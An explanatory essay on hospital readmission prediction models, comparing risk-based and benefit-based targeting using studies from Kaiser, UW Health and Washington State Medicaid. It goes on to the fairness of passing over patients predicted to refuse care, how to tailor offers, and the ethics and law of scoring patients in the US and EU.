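For *Impactibility Models* (2010), Lewis interviewed people at 30 American organisations that built, used or assessed predictive models. Almost all described attempts to find the high-risk patients whom preventive care would help. The industry calls this capacity to benefit impactibility. The ideal data would come from a programme offered at random, but few organisations had such data, so most relied on substitutes, such as giving priority to patients with heart failure or other conditions that good outpatient care can control. Orlowski and colleagues later found that choosing patients by diagnosis did not consistently reduce admissions and sometimes increased them.

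In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) estimated benefit more directly, using 1.5 million stays at Kaiser's Northern California hospitals. Their method, a causal forest, sorts patients with similar records into many small groups, chosen to bring out differences in the effect of Kaiser's follow-up programme. Within each group, it compares readmissions between patients who were assigned to the programme and patients who were not. Many of the comparison patients had left hospital before the programme began.

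The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a predicted risk of about 15% to 35%, and shrank towards zero at higher risks. The researchers then calculated what would have happened in 2018 if Kaiser had chosen the patients with the largest estimated benefit at each level of risk:

| Who gets the programme | Patients per year | Readmissions avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 25% risk or above | 39,985 | 1,246 |
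| Top 10% by benefit at each risk level | 18,993 | 1,461 |
| Top 20% by benefit at each risk level | 39,648 | 2,478 |
| Top 50% by benefit at each risk level | 102,534 | 4,458 |

According to the paper's abstract, targeting by benefit could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions. That figure comes from the last row, which requires about two and a half times as many patients in the programme. With the same number of patients, targeting by benefit is estimated to prevent twice as many readmissions.

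The doubling is itself a forecast, and because Kaiser had not assigned the programme to anyone below 25% risk, the estimates for those patients are extrapolated from sicker people. Kaiser later ran a randomised trial that used a benefit model to choose patients below that threshold. The forecast for the top 20% implies one readmission avoided for every 16 patients. The trial's result implies one for every 200 referrals, or about one for every 70 even at the favourable end of its confidence interval. The comparison is loose because the forecast also covers patients at higher risk, but it suggests the forecast was much too optimistic.

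The Kaiser model's estimates of benefit also depend on whether patients accept the programme. The model treats everyone above the threshold as having received it, although only about a third of flagged patients enrolled. A low estimate may mean that the calls would not help a patient, or that she never picks up the phone. In the first case she needs different care, but in the second she may only need a letter or a visit from a nurse before she leaves the ward.

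An earlier reanalysis of the Camden trial found fewer readmissions among patients likely to engage with the programme. The programme may work equally well for everyone who engages, in which case better outreach should help, or only for some of them, in which case the programme itself may need to change. Zhang, Doss and Huling (2026) developed a way to distinguish these possibilities in *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* and applied it to the trial.

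The method compares patients who engaged in the programme to similar patients in the control group. It assumes that patients whose records look the same would do equally well without the programme, whether or not they would have engaged with it. The Danish trial of nurse assessments gives reason to doubt this, because people who declined to take part resembled participants on paper but returned to hospital far more often. More detailed records would make the assumption safer, but records rarely show that a patient is too exhausted to talk.

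### Tests in working programmes

UW Health in Wisconsin is one of at least two American health systems that have used benefit scores to choose patients. Its score estimates how much a year of case management would save Medicare. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared 830 patients in a new programme with matched patients outside it. Among high-risk patients with high benefit scores, those in the programme had 65 fewer unplanned admissions, observation stays and emergency visits per 100 people over a year (95% confidence interval 1 to 128). Among high-risk patients with low scores, the reduction was 11, with an interval from 100 fewer to 64 more. The two intervals overlap so much that the score may not have identified which patients would benefit more.

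The score did worse with moderate-risk patients. Those with high benefit scores had about 72 more events per 100 people than their matches, though the interval just includes no difference. Smith and colleagues had developed the score on an older programme, whose patients were mostly at high risk. A hospital that buys a benefit model built elsewhere therefore has to test it again on its own patients and programme. Retesting matters more for a benefit model than for a risk model because the effect of a nurse's visit depends on what the nurse does.

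The results in Washington State look much better. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,266 high-risk adults on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. One group of clinics switched from ranking patients by risk to ranking them by predicted benefit, while the other kept ranking by risk. Staff received a monthly list without knowing which method had produced it. After the switch, emergency visits and hospital admissions fell by 92 (72 to 113) per 1,000 patients per month relative to the other clinics. Staff reached and engaged a similar share of patients under both methods, so the improvement did not depend on finding more willing people.

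The size of that effect is hard to explain. Only 31% of the patients had any contact with the programme. Among them, the reduction was 208 visits per 1,000 per month, equivalent to about 64 across all patients. If the new ranking can help only patients whom staff engage, roughly a third of the overall reduction needs another explanation, such as other differences between the clinics. Managers chose which clinics switched, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provides the care and is paid from the savings. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it is not a reliable estimate of what another health system would gain.

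Orlowski and colleagues reviewed research from 2010 to 2020 and found 20 relevant studies, but very little evidence on what happened to patients after anyone used such a model. Benefit ranking is a promising idea, but so far it has had no clear success in a randomised trial.

### The case against passing over likely refusers

Some of the companies in Lewis's interviews also tried to predict who would cooperate. They excluded or gave less priority to single parents and people with depression, schizophrenia, dementia, addictions, housing problems or a language barrier. Others lowered patients' scores for unfilled prescriptions or missed appointments.

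The main objection to ranking patients by benefit per offer is that it withdraws help from people whom hospitals have already served badly. A patient who missed appointments because nobody arranged an interpreter would lose her place in the programme for the same reason. Suppose a home-visit programme would lower everyone's risk by five percentage points, but 80% of English speakers accept it and only 40% of other patients do, because all the nurses speak English. The programme would avoid four readmissions per 100 offers in the first group and two in the second, so the second group would rank lower. If an interpreter raised that group's acceptance to 70%, the figure would be 3.5, which means most of the gap came from the lack of an interpreter.

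Whether a patient refuses care can depend heavily on the hospital, as research on leaving against medical advice shows. *Predictors of Discharge Against Medical Advice in a Tertiary Paediatric Hospital* found that the strongest predictor was which of two hospital sites had admitted the child. The odds of leaving against advice were 4.8 times as high at one site as at the other (4.2 to 5.7). The odds ratios were smaller for a mental health diagnosis (3.3), a previous departure against advice (2.1) and being Aboriginal (1.6). A model trained on these records would rate children at the site with the higher odds as likely to leave early, but it would be more useful to find out what that site does differently.

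Predictions of refusal can also confirm themselves. If a hospital stops making offers to people who once said no, it will never learn that some of them would now say yes, and its records will continue to support the original prediction. A hospital could guard against this by reserving some of its offers, perhaps one in ten, for patients chosen at random from those the model ranks low.

Lewis points out that including deprivation in a risk model moves people in poor areas up the list, because they go into hospital more often. Including it in an impactibility model moves them down if they also respond less well to a programme. Companies also interpreted missed prescriptions in different ways, some as a gap in care that a nurse could fix and others as evidence that the patient would not cooperate.

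There is also a moral case for giving priority to high-risk patients even when others would benefit more. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that some fields have strong ethical reasons to consider how badly off people are, as well as the total benefit. For readmissions, this argument supports finding something that works for the sickest patients more than it supports phone calls that do not help them. Marafino and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may need more specialised care or palliative care, which focuses on comfort and quality of life.

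Benefit also has to mean more than avoiding readmissions. The Kaiser model estimated that the programme made some patients more likely to return, particularly those who were most ill when they left. Marafino and colleagues think some of these returns may have been necessary, because nurses told patients which symptoms to come back for. A hospital that dropped these patients from the programme would improve its readmission rate but might let some of them die at home. Medicare's penalties encourage that mistake. In the 2016 financial year, a hospital could lose up to 3% of its basic payments for excess readmissions but only 0.2% for excess deaths.

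### Using predicted refusal to change the offer

The best reply to the fairness objection is to use a prediction of refusal to improve the offer. Lewis found that some organisations were doing this by trying to predict whether a patient would respond better to a brochure or a phone call, a younger or an older health coach, or a call in the morning or the afternoon. Orlowski and colleagues cite a programme in which enrolment was 11% higher in the nine months after staff began using such a model than in the three months before. There was no comparison group, so something other than the model may have caused the rise.

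Researchers have also built models to predict which patients will leave against medical advice. *A study of “left against medical advice” emergency department patients* (Ahmed, Aram and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning designed to show which factors contribute to a prediction. No trial appears to have tested whether giving ward staff such predictions helps patients to stay or makes their departure safer. A sensible trial would pair each prediction with something staff can do that day, such as treating withdrawal or finding someone to collect the patient's children.

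If a hospital displays "likely to refuse" beside a patient's name, a nurse may make a half-hearted offer, and the refusal that follows will make the model look accurate. A note that the patient needs an interpreter or has missed three phone calls gives the nurse something to act on.

Tailoring can also turn into pressure. Some of the organisations Lewis describes used credit card and marketing data to decide how to approach people, and some health plans offered gift cards or lower insurance charges. Calling when a patient is free removes an obstacle, but using her shopping history to find the message she is least able to resist does not respect her choice, even if it lowers her risk. A hospital can ask whether staff would be comfortable telling the patient why they approached her that way.

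Doctors cannot avoid these problems by relying on their own judgement. *Preventing hospital readmissions importance of impactibility* (Steventon and Billings, 2017) describes a patient with diabetes, heart failure and alcohol problems. It suggests that his repeated refusal of alcohol treatment might make him "not very impactible", and that judging this takes clinical experience. But his refusal of alcohol treatment is weak evidence of whether he would accept help with his heart tablets. Orlowski and colleagues report that clinicians' choices also reflect sympathy or dislike for the patient, and that some clinicians left people out because of language barriers.

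### What a good offer includes

Staff should ask what the patient wants before they act on her risk score. If they begin with "you are high risk and we recommend a nurse", she can only agree or object. If they first ask the hypothetical 74-year-old what worries her about going home, she might mention her husband's dementia, and help with his care might do more for her than a nurse for herself.

A patient's answers may do little to improve the model. Steventon and Billings cite a study that asked patients with heart disease 11 questions about how prepared they felt to leave hospital. The answers added little to LACE's predictions, but the researchers thought they might still help staff improve care. The same is probably true of patients' goals, which can shape an offer even if they do not predict who will return.

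Staff should then explain the flag. They could tell the invented patient how many people in 100 with her score died or were readmitted, which parts of her record raised the score, and how much the care on offer might lower her risk. This is easy with LACE, which has only four inputs. If the score comes from a language model that reads discharge notes, staff may not know why it is high, and they should say so instead of guessing.

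A patient who refuses one kind of help may accept another. Her reason is the best guide to what to suggest next:

| Reason for refusing | What staff could offer instead |
|---|---|
| Feels well | A list of warning signs, a number to call and one phone call within a few days |
| Already has a home nurse | A shared plan, so that the existing nurse covers the same points |
| Too ill or exhausted | A fresh medical assessment before discharge, then help that asks little of her |
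| Does not want strangers at home | A clinic visit or a phone call |
| Too many appointments | Fewer, combined appointments |
| Caring for someone else | Help for the person she looks after |
| Cost | A clear answer about what her insurance covers |

Some evidence suggests that lighter care can work as well as heavier care. *Transitional Care Interventions From Hospital to Community to Reduce Health Care Use*, a review that combined many trials, found that the simplest programmes reduced the use of health services most. Simple and moderately complex programmes together were associated with 18% to 55% fewer readmissions than usual care, a far larger reduction than in most trials of model-based programmes. The trials differed in their patients as well as their programmes, so the ranking does not show that a given patient would do better with less help.

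The review also found that a programme's complexity generally made no difference to uptake, so replacing a home visit with a phone call may not raise acceptance by itself. Lighter alternatives could still give some support to people who have already refused the first offer, but the trials in the review did not test offering them after a refusal.

Staff should record which care the patient refused and the reason in the patient's own words, and keep refusals separate from unanswered calls. A note such as "Declined home nurse, would accept phone call" is more useful to the next clinician than "non-compliant", which can lead them to expect trouble.

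A refusal should also be easy to reverse. Patients often decide on the day they leave, when they are relieved to be going home, and some will feel differently after two nights alone. The hospital can give a phone number to every patient who refuses, and call once to ask whether anything has changed. The call should come within two or three days, because nearly half of the 30-day readmissions in the Mayo Clinic data analysed by Alkayali and colleagues happened in the first week.

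Finally, a patient who refuses the offered care should not lose anything else. She should keep her prescriptions and follow-up appointments, and her refusal should not lower her place on the list next time. A hospital breaks this rule if its model counts past refusals against the patient, even if nobody on the ward intends to punish her.

These steps are inexpensive and most are ordinary good practice, but no trial appears to have tested them separately for patients flagged by a readmission model. A hospital could randomise the wording or order of its offer and compare how many patients accept, how many return and how many feel pressured. Acceptance alone would be a poor measure of success, because pressure can increase it.

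### Whose values the model reflects

In 2019 the ethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that medical AI could revive paternalism by ranking treatments according to a goal the patient had not chosen. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how well they prolonged life, although some patients would accept a somewhat shorter life for fewer side effects. She wanted such systems to let patients' values affect the ranking.

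The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. He argued that a doctor and patient can reject a system's advice, and that more data could make the advice more personal. This reply works fairly well for a flagged patient, who can decline the care she is offered, but not for an unflagged patient, who gets no advice to accept or reject.

Jonathan Birch and colleagues made a related argument in 2022 about the thresholds in diagnostic AI. A threshold sets how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught, and patients disagree about that. A hospital that offers visits only above a 20% readmission risk has likewise made that choice for all its patients. Someone who lives alone and enjoys company might want visits at 5%, while someone who hates having strangers in the house might refuse them at 50%.

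A low threshold does little harm to patients who do not want visits, because they can refuse, but a high threshold does more harm because people who would have welcomed help never hear about it. At Kaiser's 25% cut-off, the invented patient would get no call even if she wanted one. Hospitals could let any patient ask for the service, though confident patients with active families would probably ask most often. Lewis considers it an advantage that predictive models do not depend on the wishes of patients and relatives. A hospital with few places would do better to keep some for people who ask and fill the rest from the model's list.

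Building patients' preferences into the model is less attractive than having staff ask each patient, which takes a minute or two. A model could learn that 74-year-old women with heart failure usually accept a nurse, but a particular woman may still refuse.

### Refusing the model as well as the care

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse the use of AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning. They argued that AI may weaken doctors' role in helping patients form and act on their own values, that AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and that a patient may reasonably worry about how the spread of AI will affect society, even if the system would help her.

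One reply is that a doctor's unaided judgement is also biased and hard to inspect, and is often less accurate. Steventon and Billings cite a study in which doctors' predictions of readmission had an AUC of about 0.58 and case managers' predictions had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Another reply is that hospitals may not be able to run one service with AI and another without it, particularly once models are part of the records software. If many patients withdrew, the model would also have less data about people like them and might predict their risk less well.

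A limited right to refuse scoring looks practical for readmission models. Kaiser's ward teams can already add patients to its programme by hand, so a patient who objects to the score could still get an offer based on her doctor's judgement. She might lose a useful warning, but she is entitled to take that risk with her own care. Removing her records from the data used to train future models is a separate and harder request. Patients could use either right only if hospitals told them that a score exists, and published accounts of these programmes rarely mention hospitals doing so.

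### What the law requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020) already requires American hospitals in the Medicare programme to have a discharge planning process that "focuses on the patient's goals and treatment preferences". The reason given in the Federal Register (2019) is that patients who have better information and a plan that fits their goals may be less likely to return to hospital. According to CMS (2019), similar duties apply to psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, small rural hospitals and home health agencies. A separate Medicare condition gives patients the right to take part in developing their plan of care.

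These rules let a hospital use a readmission score without showing it to patients. But a hospital would have trouble meeting the rules if it sent every flagged patient the same referral without asking what she wanted. A patient's refusal of a nursing facility also indicates her preferences, so the hospital should continue planning with the options she will accept.

Since May 2025, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. LACE uses none of these characteristics directly, but the benefit model in Washington State uses age, sex and race. A hospital that passed over patients because they needed an interpreter or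 had schizophrenia could also face a claim of discrimination by national origin or disability, even if a model predicted that they would not cooperate.

Rules on transparency are less settled. A federal rule published in January 2024 required makers of certified health-record software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, the data used to develop it and how the developer checked it for fairness. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements. A hospital choosing a model would be wise to write them into its contract in case they are removed. Neither of these federal rules gives patients a right to opt out of being scored.

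The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that predicts a patient's readmission to guide her care could count as high-risk. Under a separate part of the Act, so could a system that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for health services. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals that use such a system must assign trained staff to oversee it.

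The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for public services and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties for medical devices do not yet apply in late 2026. The Act does not create a general right to refuse AI in health care. EU data protection law comes closer, because it restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. That restriction would usually not cover a readmission flag that a nurse reviews before making an offer, but it might cover a system that automatically decided who received no offer.
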